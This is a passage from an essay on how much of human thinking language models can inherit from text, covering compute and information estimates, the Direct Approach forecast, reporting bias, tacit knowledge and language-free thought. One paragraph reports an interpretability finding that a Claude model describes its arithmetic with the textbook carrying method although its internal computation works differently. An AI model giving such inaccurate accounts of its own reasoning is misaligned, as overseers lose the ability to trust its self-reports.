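| Source code | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| Piano music | 2.99 | 2.63 |
| Speech recordings | 4.90 | 4.18 |
| Bacterial DNA | 2.09 | 1.94 |

The model also learned from examples to pick the larger of two three-digit numbers. It was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other and 68% when they differed by a fifteenth. People also find numbers harder to compare when they are close together. Prediction loss on the binary digits of π stayed at one bit per digit, no better than guessing, since nothing in the digits reveals the rule behind them.

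By the rule of thumb used earlier for Llama 3, this training took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 20,000 times less than Llama 3's pretraining. It therefore seems possible to produce at least a rudimentary version of a newborn's evolved ability to learn whatever language it encounters, with little compute and without training on human text.

Human text still influenced the project indirectly. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their language generator by how well training on its output transferred to natural language, which is a small outer search with human language as the test. The people who designed the generator also already knew the statistics of text. Choosing settings this way takes far less information from text than pretraining does, but the experiment still doesn't show that a learner of this kind would emerge with no human influence.

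The ability is also limited. A model can predict text well by tracking which strings tend to follow which, and this model's modest lead over PPMd on source code suggests that much of its score needs nothing deeper. After a million bytes, which is only about 200,000 English words and at most 2% of what a child hears by adolescence, it still predicts Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models do. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich suggest training on real text and artificial languages together, which would make their method a supplement to human data.

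### Culture as distillation

Even an excellent learner needs good material to learn from, and people get most of theirs from earlier generations. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope describes culture as a kind of distillation, because each generation provides better "training data" for the next. He was arguing against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which AI abilities suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did when culture took off.

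His rough calculation assumes that a brain makes two learning updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. If only one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution does. Even if the fraction were a thousand times smaller, culture would still be about 100 times faster. The comparison treats one update in a brain as worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection, which is hard to check.

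Pope infers that people became capable at so many things because culture, and later science, kept expanding what they could learn from, not because of a small change to the brain's design. This supports training on text, which holds much of what culture has accumulated. But a chimpanzee raised in a human home hears plenty of speech and never learns to talk, so a learner also needs the ability to absorb culture. A child inherits that ability, whereas a language model has to develop it from the same text that supplies the knowledge.

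## How much of the search is inherited, counted in computation and in bits

FLOPs and bits help measure what a language model gets from genes and culture. FLOPs count the computation used in a search, and bits count the information in what the search found. A discovery can take very few bits to write down even if finding it took an enormous number of FLOPs, which is why learning it from someone who already knows it can take so little computation.

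### The gap in computation

The largest training run with a public estimate produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's evolution anchor is 10^41 FLOP. The gap is

10^41 / (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14

or slightly more than 14 orders of magnitude.

Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about the first run of 10^27 FLOP. Someone has probably trained a larger model since then, but most developers keep their figures private. This makes little difference to the comparison, because the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and another year of that growth would close less than one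 of the 14 orders of magnitude. At that pace, training runs would reach the anchor in about 20 years.

The anchor is much less certain. Ahuja and Schmidt derived an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP from solar energy, assuming that organisms turn energy into computation as efficiently as the human body does. Using the brain's efficiency instead gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP. Either figure leaves a gap of about 14 orders of magnitude. An earlier calculation assumed that organisms compute as efficiently as physics allows, which raised the bound by four to six orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt published their work as a draft that they had not fully checked.

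Imitation accounts for only part of the gap, and nobody knows how much. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that engineers might save between 5 and 25 orders of magnitude of computation by avoiding much of evolution's waste, without any human data. If they save 5, about 9 orders remain to be explained by imitation and better learning methods, and if they save 10, only about 4 remain. If they save 25, a search with no human data could in principle take less computation than Grok 4 did.

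The two amounts of computation also produced different things. Evolution produced people, and Grok 4 is not a substitute for a person. Newer models aren't either, at least by one test. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from the institute's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee. If a model that did meet it took 10^30 FLOP to train, the gap would shrink to 11 orders of magnitude.

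A fairer way to measure this would be to train two systems by the same method, one with human data and one without, and compare what each needed to reach the same level of skill. On open-ended tasks, the system without human data may never reach that level, as happened with Karpathy's early web-browsing project.

### What a demonstration is worth

Suppose a task has 20 steps with 10 options at each, only one sequence works, and the reward comes only at the end. There are 10^20 possible sequences, so a learner that guesses at random needs about 10^20 attempts on average, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion attempts per second.

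A person who knows the answer can write it down in 20 digits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one option out of 10 takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, so the whole sequence takes

20 × log₂ 10 ≈ 66 bits

A learner that sees those 66 bits once can skip the 10^20 attempts.

This example overstates the usual value of demonstrations, because most tasks give some sign of progress along the way. If the learner finds out after every *m* steps whether it is right so far, and can keep the part that worked, it can search *m* steps at a time, which takes about (20/*m*) × 10^*m* attempts in total.

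| When feedback arrives | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Only after all 20 steps | 10^20 |
| Every 10 steps | 2 × 10^10 |
| Every 5 steps | 400,000 |
| Every 2 steps | 1,000 |
| Every step | 200 |

The demonstration carries 66 bits in every row, but it saves 10^20 attempts in the first row and only 200 in the last.

Evolution often rewarded partial progress. A patch of light-sensitive cells helps an animal long before its descendants have a lens, and each generation starts from a design that already works. Natural selection could therefore build a brain in small steps, whereas guessing a whole one at once would never have succeeded. But rewards for partial progress were sometimes much scarcer. Citrate use was so rare among Lenski's bacteria probably because the early steps towards it brought little benefit by themselves.

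Imitation should therefore save the most search when the intermediate steps bring no reward. Henrich's seal hunt is partly like this, since a hunter who gets most of the steps right may still go hungry. Imitation should save much less on skills such as walking, where each small improvement keeps the learner upright a little longer.

If a million of the 10^20 sequences succeed, random guessing needs only about 10^14 attempts, so a demonstration saves less. A learner that has memorised 20 digits also has to start again when the task changes. The saving carries over to new problems only if the learner has picked up something more general from many demonstrations.

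### Bits in the genome

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes 2 bits, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes counts a full byte for each letter.) Much of the genome seems to do little for the organism. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that selection preserves only about 8% of it. That is roughly 5 × 10^8 bits, or 60 megabytes, only part of which concerns the brain.

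Selection is also limited in how quickly it can add information. David MacKay worked out one limit for an idealised population in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). Each individual has a genome of *G* bits, each bit is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. Parents have twice as many offspring as the population can hold, and the fitter half survive.

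If offspring differ from a single parent only through mutation, the population gains about one good bit per generation. When two parents mix their genes, it can gain around √*G* bits, where *G* is the genome's size in bits. For a genome of 5 × 10^8 bits, that is about 22,000. Mixing spreads the offspring's scores over a range of about √*G*, and keeping the better half raises the average by a fraction of that range.

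Robert Worden reached a much lower limit in *A speed limit for evolution* (1995). He counted only the genetic information that shows up in an organism's traits and concluded that a species typically gains at most a few bits of it per generation. Any one part of the organism, such as the brain, usually gains a small fraction of a bit. By his calculation, the human brain differs from the chimpanzee brain by at most 5 kilobytes of genetic design information, about as much as two pages of plain text.

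The two limits differ so much mainly because MacKay's model lets selection act on every gene at once, with each gene adding its own small benefit. Both are theoretical upper limits that depend on their assumptions, not measurements of how fast human brains evolved.

### Bits in the training text

The less predictable a text is, the more information it contains. Researchers usually measure this information in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) uses a figure of 1.69 nats per token from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla models. This is the study's estimate of the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor of the models' training text.

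At the Chinchilla figure of 1.69 nats (2.4 bits) per token, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens hold about 3.7 × 10^13 bits, or 4.6 terabytes. That figure is equivalent to 0.54 bits per character. Liu also collected older estimates for English, some from people guessing the next letter and others from file-compression contests, and most are around 0.8 bits per character. Using 0.8 would raise the total to about 5.4 × 10^13 bits.

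Even the lower total is more than 70,000 times the functional part of the genome. Text has room for a description of whatever genes contribute to human thinking, though it may not contain one. Most of these bits record which of several reasonable things a writer happened to say, and no model could learn to predict them. Llama 3 couldn't have stored them anyway, since its 70 billion weights hold only about 10^12 bits, or 3% of the total.

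### Why bits don't measure the cost of a search

Bits measure how much it takes to write down what a search found, which is a poor guide to how many attempts the search took. In the table above, the same 66 bits took anywhere from 200 attempts to 10^20. The 12 random letters in Yudkowsky's hash example come to only 56 bits, however hard they are to recover from the hash.

Tossing a coin 500 million times would produce as many bits as there are in the functional genome, but the result would be worthless.

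Dividing FLOPs by bits gives a number with little meaning. Evolution used about 2 × 10^32 FLOP for each functional bit of the human genome, while Llama 3's pretraining used about 6 × 10^12 FLOP for each bit of its weights. This difference doesn't show that Llama 3's training was more efficient, because the two kinds of bits do different things. Estimating how much computation imitation needs requires knowing how the accuracy of a copy relates to the computation used to train it.

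### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed such a link, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach. They assume that if a judge can't tell a system's work from a skilled person's, the system is at least as competent as the person. Their example is a chess program that a grandmaster can tell from a human grandmaster only after 250 moves on average. Most games end well before that, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. They don't assume the reverse, since a program can be excellent at Go and play nothing like a person.

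The method starts by asking how much text a perfect judge would need. Take the kettle example again, with 70% of people writing "stove" and 30% "hob", and a model that gives each word 50%. A judge who knows these probabilities reads completions that all come from the same unknown source. Each "stove" multiplies the odds that the source is human by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each "hob" multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the source is human, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

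D = 0.7 ln 1.4 + 0.3 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.08 nats

per completion. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is also the difference between the model's cross-entropy loss, 0.69, and the lowest possible loss, 0.61. Training that lowers the loss therefore makes the model harder to tell from a person.

A judge with no initial opinion starts at even odds, whose logarithm is zero. After *n* tokens, the logarithm has risen to about *nD*, so the judge reaches the chosen odds after

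n ≈ ln(odds) / D

tokens. For odds of 20 to 1, ln 20 is about 3. A model with a divergence of 0.1 nats per token gives itself away after about 30 tokens. At 0.0003 nats, it would last about 10,000 tokens, which is longer than most scientific papers. Barnett and Besiroglu's full formula also allows for judges who stop at the wrong answer, which shortens these lengths by about a tenth.

The formula gives each token equal weight as evidence, although each token in real text depends on the ones before it. Barnett and Besiroglu handle this by assuming that the statistics of language stay the same throughout and that any long enough sample represents the whole. They accept that neither assumption is strictly true.

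Human judges also need more text than a perfect judge. Barnett and Besiroglu account for this by multiplying the length a perfect judge needs by a "slowdown factor" *s*. In their example, a person comparing a painting with a generated image looks for odd details, while a perfect judge could get strong evidence from a single pixel.

### From accuracy to FLOPs

The last step uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to many trained models that relates loss to computation. Under the law from the Chinchilla study, Liu calculates that a model trained with *C* FLOP in the most efficient way has a divergence of about

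D ≈ 1070 / C^0.154

nats per token. Because the exponent is so small, doubling the length of text that can fool a judge takes about 100 times the computation. For GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the divergence would be 0.14 nats. A judge with a slowdown of 10 who wanted odds of 10 to 1 would need about 170 tokens, or 150 words.

Barnett and Besiroglu chose scientific writing as the skill that would make AI transformative, and polled Epoch staff for the two unknown numbers. The middle of the poll's range was a slowdown of about 53 and a required length of about 21,000 tokens. At the 90% confidence they used, or odds of 9 to 1, the model would need a divergence of

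53 × ln 9 / 21,000 ≈ 0.0055 nats

and the scaling law puts the cost at about 2 × 10^34 FLOP. This is 40 million times Grok 4's training run, and about 5 million times less than the evolution anchor.

The figure of 2 × 10^34 FLOP is an upper bound, because there may be ways to automate good reasoning that take less computation than copying people almost perfectly. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* therefore moves the estimates towards 10^25 FLOP, which would lower this one to about 5 × 10^31. The figure also assumes the efficiency of 2023 methods, so later improvements in training would reduce the computation needed.

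### Objections to the estimate

The slowdown factor of 53 came from opinions rather than an experiment, and the compute estimate is extremely sensitive to it. A sharper judge has a lower slowdown, which raises the estimate. Liu also estimated the slowdown from a 2023 online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether the other party was a bot. They were right 60% to 70% of the time, which suggests a slowdown between 5 and 14. This range is rough because the game used several different bots and Liu had a usable training estimate for only one of them. With a slowdown of 10 instead of 53, the same calculation gives about 10^39 FLOP, only 100 times less than the evolution anchor.

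A single slowdown factor may not be realistic either. According to Epoch AI, people identified images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 54% of the time. Once the obvious flaws disappear, people may have almost no clues left, while a perfect judge could still detect small differences.

Liu's main objection is cost. A typical 4,000-word paper is about 27 times longer than the 150 words GPT-4 could manage, and training a model to write one would take about 2 billion times as much computation. If GPT-4 cost $10 million to train, the new model would cost as much as the whole world produces in 200 years. Liu concluded that the first human-level AI would not be a scaled-up GPT-4 and would need other improvements, such as better data or a better architecture. Barnett and Besiroglu could accept this, since they offered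 only an upper limit on the computation needed.

The scaling law is also open to doubt, because DeepMind fitted it to models trained on internet text, while the Direct Approach extends it by many orders of magnitude and applies it to scientific papers. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports that Epoch found inconsistencies in DeepMind's data when it tried to reproduce the law, and that correcting them makes the forecast dates earlier.

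The method also needs a very precise value for the lowest possible loss, because it subtracts that value from the model's loss to get the divergence, and the target divergence is only 0.0055 nats. Estimates of 0.54 and 0.8 bits per character differ by about 0.8 nats per token, nearly 150 times the target. Part of that difference comes from using different texts, and most of the older estimates are only upper limits. Even so, nobody can confirm from the loss alone that a model is within 0.0055 nats of the lowest possible loss.

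An average over all tokens can also hide what matters. A model could get nearly every word of a paper right and still fail at the few steps most important to the argument. Adding web text unrelated to science can lower the overall loss without making the model a better scientist. An important new paper differs from earlier ones in the respect that makes it important, so a model could write convincing ordinary papers and never produce an important one.

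### How the forecast has held up

Epoch AI converted the FLOP requirement into dates using projected spending, chip prices and improvements in training methods. The published model gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, a median of 2029, and a 57% chance by 2030. Another version, quoted by Convergence Analysis, has a median of 2033. Epoch's employee test suggests that AI could not yet replace its researchers in late 2026, but the median date is still ahead, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

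There is better evidence against the assumption that competence requires a close copy. If Grok 4 had been trained only to predict text, the scaling law would give it a divergence of about 0.08 nats, and even a judge with a slowdown of 53 would reach odds of 20 to 1 after about 1,900 tokens. Models of its generation can build entire applications, which is much more than writing 1,900 convincing tokens. Yet the best commercial detectors and people who use chatbots a lot can identify machine-written text with very high accuracy.

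Both facts make sense because developers continue training these models after pretraining, which moves their writing away from what people would have written. Models became competent well before their writing was indistinguishable from human writing, which is consistent with an upper bound. The further training also makes the bound less useful, because the systems that matter most are no longer trained only to copy human writing.

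Barnett and Besiroglu suggested tests that could narrow the estimate. In one, volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person wrote it. In another, researchers would use the method to predict the computation needed for human-level chess or Go and compare the prediction with what developers used.

### The stock of human text

A model that copies people this closely would also need enough text to learn from. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, after adjusting for quality and repetition, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The central estimate is 20 times what Llama 3 used. The paper projects that developers will have used all of this text by some point between 2026 and 2032 if the trends continue.

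The Direct Approach would need far more. Spending 2 × 10^34 FLOP in the most efficient way under the Chinchilla law takes about 10^18 tokens, more than 3,000 times the estimated stock. A larger model could not make up the difference. In the scaling law, the amount of text contributes its own term to the loss, which stays however many weights the model has. With *T* tokens of text, and the constants that Epoch AI uses, this term is

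411 / T^0.28

For 300 trillion tokens, that is about 0.036 nats. A perfect judge could therefore identify even an infinitely large model at odds of 20 to 1 after about 80 tokens. A judge 53 times slower would need about 4,400 tokens, which is less than the average scientific paper, at about 5,600 tokens by Epoch AI's estimate.

The law describes training in which a model trains on new text throughout. A method that learned more from each token, or from repeated passes over the same text, could do better with the same amount of text. Without such a method, public human text would run out long before a model could imitate people for the 21,000 tokens in Epoch's central estimate.

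## What written text leaves out of human thinking

Some aspects of human thinking are only under-represented in text, meaning that they appear rarely or in misleading proportions, and a good enough learner could recover them. Others are invisible, because people would write the same words whatever the truth about them, and no amount of text would help. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) borrows an illustration from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Everyone has a box that only they can look into, and everyone calls what is inside a "beetle". People can talk about beetles whether or not their boxes hold the same thing, so a transcript can't reveal what is in any of them.

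The main omissions are the process behind finished work, skills that people can't explain, causes they don't notice, facts too obvious to mention, and what people perceive and do with their bodies. A broader worry is that much human thinking doesn't use language at all.

### Drafts, dead ends and failed guesses

Finished writing usually gives a conclusion and the case for it, but not how the writer got there. In *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, a BBC talk, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that the scientific paper is a fraud because it misrepresents how scientists think, not because they make up facts. He said that scientists write the results section as if they had no reason for collecting their observations, then pretend in the discussion section to ask whether the observations mean anything. He argued that research actually starts with a guess, which determines which experiments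 are worth doing.

Later writers complained that papers also leave out failure. *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"* (Howitt and Wilson, 2014) describes papers as a sanitised version of how scientists reach their conclusions. Imperial College London's *How should we teach the fact that science is messy?* (2014) points out that students therefore rarely see the mess and failure along the way. *Why science needs to talk about failure*, by the science writer Philip Ball, blames a research culture that rewards only success, although breakthroughs often come from experiments that go wrong.

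Suppose a chemist tries 40 catalysts for a reaction and publishes only the one that works. Readers who want to run the same reaction can skip the 39 failed attempts. But someone working on a slightly different reaction doesn't learn which catalysts failed, information that might have ruled out whole families of them.

A model that learns from finished proofs has a similar problem, because it sees few examples of a writer going wrong, noticing, and turning back. Some text does record this process, including laboratory notebooks, forum threads and the revision histories of computer code. Patel noted that current models can abandon a failing approach, but they may not have learned this from text alone, because developers also trained them by reinforcement learning. The origin of a good guess is harder to recover from text. Medawar thought that hypotheses arrive "along uncharted by-ways of thought",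 and a scientist may have nothing to write down about how they arrived.

### Skills that people can't explain

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know how to do but can't fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers towards the side of the fall, and the radius of the curve that restores balance is

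r = v² / (g tan θ)

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of lean. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At twice the speed, it is about 117. Hardly any cyclists know this formula, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had announced. None succeeded from published articles alone, and all those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser. For example, one wire had to be short, and a builder could get this right by copying an existing laser without knowing that the length mattered.

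The laser and the bicycle are different problems for a system that learns from text. The early laser articles left out that the wire had to be short, but once somebody noticed this, they could write it down. Reading can't teach someone to balance on a bicycle, because the skill connects sensations to movements and takes practice.

Imitation learning doesn't need the explanation, however, if its training data records the performance. English speakers say "a big red balloon" and find "a red big balloon" odd, but few could state the rule. A language model can learn the order from millions of examples, much as the small models in the BabyLM competition learned grammar that nobody had explained to them. Tacit knowledge is therefore much less of an obstacle when the performance is text, as in writing and programming. But most of the work of building the laser happened at a workbench, so a model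 trained on the articles has no more information than the laboratories Collins studied.

Text records ordinary jobs only in part. Employees write emails and reports, but they also learn from colleagues in person how the work is really done. Models' lack of this knowledge may be one reason none of them passed Epoch AI's employee trial, though the trial doesn't separate this cause from others.

### Causes that people don't notice

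People also give wrong explanations for their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position might have had an effect, practically everyone denied it.

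Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by working out a plausible reason from common beliefs about such choices, not by observing the actual cause. Their evidence was that outsiders who had only heard a description of an experiment often guessed the same causes that participants reported. If they are right, a written explanation of a choice may contain little more than common opinion about why people make such choices.

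In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can accurately report whatever they are attending to during a task, and that saying it aloud slows them down without changing the course of their thinking much. Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked participants afterwards about causes they had never attended to. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 aloud might say that 24 times 30 is 720, that 24 times 6 is 144, and that the total is 864. That is a good record of the steps, but it doesn't reveal how the person remembered that 6 times 4 is 24.

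The two positions are compatible. People could write down the steps they attend to but seldom do, so those steps are under-represented in text. Causes that people never attend to are missing from their explanations, but may still show in records of what they did. For example, a shop's sales figures would show how shelf position affects what customers buy, even though their reviews don't mention it. A system trained to predict both the sales and the reviews would have to learn the real cause as well as the customers' mistaken explanation.

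Language models seem to have learned the human style of explanation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traces how one version of Claude adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out that it must end in 5, and together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is how people explain addition in the text it learned from.

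### What is too obvious to mention

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme gave the name "reporting bias" to the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text and used Knext, a program that extracts general claims from sentences. Knext extracted the claim that a person may have eyes 934,721 times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen 1,568 times. In the web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. Phrases saying that someone was late were 15 times as common as phrases saying that someone was on time.

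Accidents are easier to check because official figures exist. The last column of this table divides the mentions by the crashes.

| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The text covers more than one year and one country, so only the differences between the rows mean much, and these are very large. A reader who judged crash frequency by mentions would conclude that planes crash more than twice as often as motorcycles.

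Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias by two habits. People leave out what the listener already knows or can infer, which the philosopher Paul Grice described as a rule of conversation, and they talk about what interests them. Nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it". Roughly,

mentions ∝ how often it happens × how likely people are to report it

Brown hair gets 1.55 times as many mentions as red hair in the web text. If brown hair were 20 times as common, people would have to be about 13 times as likely to mention someone's hair color when it is red as when it is brown. The counts alone can't separate how common a hair color is from how likely people are to mention it.

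Text provides other ways to separate them. Some writers state how common red hair is. Others take the usual case for granted, and Gordon and Van Durme give examples of what a system could infer from that. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. They also list things they think people never state, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. But every alibi in a detective story depends on that fact, so learning it helps a model predict what the detective concludes.

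Obvious facts therefore do appear in text, but they are under-represented. A language model is also better placed to learn them than Knext was, because it predicts what comes next in a given context instead of counting mentions. After a question about whether people have spleens, the likely answer is yes. Current chatbots have no trouble with questions like this. The bias should cause more errors when a model has to judge how common something is and nobody has written down the figure.

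### Perception and movement

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People therefore find the older skills effortless and have little to say about them.

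If Moravec is right, this limits how much of evolution's search a text-trained system can inherit. Small animals that did little besides sense and move account for most of the 10^41 FLOP in Cotra's estimate. Text has the most information about what people added at the very end, and it reflects earlier results only to the extent that they affect what people write.

Language can carry only a small fraction of what the senses take in. Xie and Alanwar collect estimates that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion. An hour of continuous talk comes to about 18 kilobytes, compared with 450 gigabytes of sensory input. Gwern points out that most of that input is repetitive, so the ratio exaggerates the loss.

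Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an entry number in a table that speaker and listener share. "Car" makes a listener imagine a box on wheels because the listener has seen cars. Text contains the entry numbers and the relations between them, but the senses supply the contents. The closest human comparison to learning from text alone is someone born blind, who learns from language what animals look like. Such people's knowledge of animals' appearance agrees with sighted people's on most points and differs most on colour, so text seems to preserve much of the structure of what people see. It can't supply the experience itself, and it mostly leaves out the detailed forces and timing of movements, which cameras and motion sensors can record.

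Adding images to a model's training doesn't automatically solve the problem. When two sources of information disagree, an ideal observer gives each one a weight that depends on its reliability:

w(image) = (1/σ²(image)) / (1/σ²(image) + 1/σ²(text))

Here σ is the typical error of each source. If a picture seems to contain 14 objects with a typical error of 1, and a caption gives 10 with a typical error of 2, the picture gets a weight of 0.8 and the best estimate is 13.2. Xie and Alanwar tested six models that accept both images and text on similar conflicts. The models shifted their weights in the right direction as reliability changed, but only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would, and many of their answers copied the text.

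They also tested robots that follow written instructions. One policy did the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task. When the layout of the scene had always revealed the task in training, it did so in 0%. It had learned to ignore the words, presumably because it had never needed them. A second system, π0.5, followed a changed instruction in 28% of the same trials and completed neither task in 42%.

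These results show that, 38 years after Moravec's book, a fluent model can still lack a dependable connection between words and what it sees or does. They don't show that machines can't learn perception or movement, because the problem in the robot tests was training data in which two cues always agreed.

### Thinking that doesn't use language

All this assumes that much of thinking can be put into words. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that language isn't necessary for any form of thought that researchers have tested. Their main evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Some of these people can barely produce or understand sentences, yet they solve maths problems, reason about causes, plan, and work out what other people believe. In brain scans of healthy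 adults, the areas that respond to sentences are largely inactive during these tasks. Conversely, people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have close to typical language along with an intellectual disability.

Formal logic was the hardest case, since it looks most like language. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested two men with profound aphasia, whose scores on grammar tests were at or near chance. The men saw pairs of number lists and had to find the rule that turned one list into the other. One found 19 of 25 rules and the other 39 of 40, so they did no worse than people without brain damage. On a standard puzzle with geometric patterns, they scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages. *Separating logic and language*, an MIT news article by Michalowski, reports that the men could also convey the rules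 with gestures or a sketch.

Two patients are enough to show that adults can reason this way without grammar, but not that children could learn to reason without language. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that deaf children who grow up without a sign language are slower to develop some kinds of reasoning, although they still learn mathematics and build complex explanations.

The New York Times (2024) reported that the linguist Noam Chomsky and others reject the view that language is mainly for communication. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, objects that Fedorenko and colleagues never define "language" or "thought". He thinks that people mostly use language silently, to talk to themselves, and that putting a thought into words forms the thought. By "language" he means an internal operation that combines elements into larger structures, so losing words and grammar may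 not count as losing language in his sense. This definition protects his position from the aphasia evidence but also makes the position harder to test.

Other critics point out that aphasia patients with worse language often do worse on other tasks, and that a verbal task can interfere with a non-verbal one done at the same time. Kean and colleagues reply that strokes that damage language areas often damage neighbouring areas too, and that many interference studies lack a control task of equal difficulty. They accept that words can help people think by compressing ideas and holding intermediate results, as digits and diagrams do. The evidence best supports this weaker role for language.

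Benjamin Riley took the 2024 paper as a reason to doubt that language models could become intelligent. The newsletter writer rollofthedice2, in *The Larger Language Mistake*, replies that if language reflects thought, its structure has to correlate with the structure of thought. This is the better argument, because where thinking happens in the brain doesn't determine how much of it a reader can work out from what people write. Kean and colleagues cite studies in which language models reasoned unreliably but did much better once researchers translated the problems into formal logic for a separate program to solve. But models have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so starting with text no longer seems to imply difficulty with formal reasoning.

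The patients' task shows how a learner can recover a thought that nobody has put into words. If 1 2 3 becomes 3 2 1, the rule might be to reverse the list or to sort it from largest to smallest. If 8 6 then becomes 6 8, only reversal fits, whereas 2 5 becoming 5 2 would have fit both rules. A model's ability to recover people's unspoken reasoning therefore depends on whether they have written down enough varied results to rule out the alternatives.

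## Recovering or recording the thinking that text leaves out

A writer's unstated reasoning affects the words on the page, so a system that predicts text can predict better by working out that reasoning. Suppose someone solving a physics problem writes that a ball thrown straight up at 20 metres per second reaches its highest point after 2 seconds. The writer has left out that the ball's speed is zero at the top and that gravity slows it by about 10 metres per second every second. A model that can supply those steps will give "2" a high probability instead of having to guess.

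The probability that one particular line of thought, z, lies behind a text is

p(z | text) = p(z) · p(text | z) / p(text)

where p(text) is the total of p(z) · p(text | z) over all the possible lines of thought. The formula also shows the limit of the argument, which is that many different thoughts can lead to the same words. Suppose 60% of people work out 15 × 16 by adding 15 × 10 and 15 × 6, the other 40% turn it into 30 × 8, and both groups are equally likely to get it right. Someone who reads "15 × 16 = 240" learns nothing about the method, and the probabilities stay at 60% and 40%. But suppose the writer put 230, a slip that 2% of the first group make and only 0.1% of the second. The probability that the writer added 15 × 10 and 15 × 6 is then

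(0.6 × 0.02) / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.001) ≈ 97%

Mistakes and intermediate results are good evidence of how someone was thinking, and finished writing mostly leaves them out.

The same problem affects single words. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that the others shared theirs.

Either method works if the model only needs to get 240, but a model that is supposed to reproduce how a particular scientist arrived at a good guess needs the method that scientist used.

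### Rewarding thoughts that help prediction

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write hidden reasoning while reading ordinary web pages. An earlier method, STaR, had a model explain its answers to set questions, trained it on the explanations that led to right answers, and repeated the process. In Quiet-STaR, the model predicts the text that comes next instead of answering set questions.

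The researchers started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Training has three steps:

1. After every token of a passage, the model writes several short candidate thoughts.
2. The model predicts the following tokens with and without each thought. A small added network decides how much weight the prediction made with the thought should get.
3. Reinforcement learning makes a thought more likely if it raised the probability of the real next tokens by more than the average thought at that point did.

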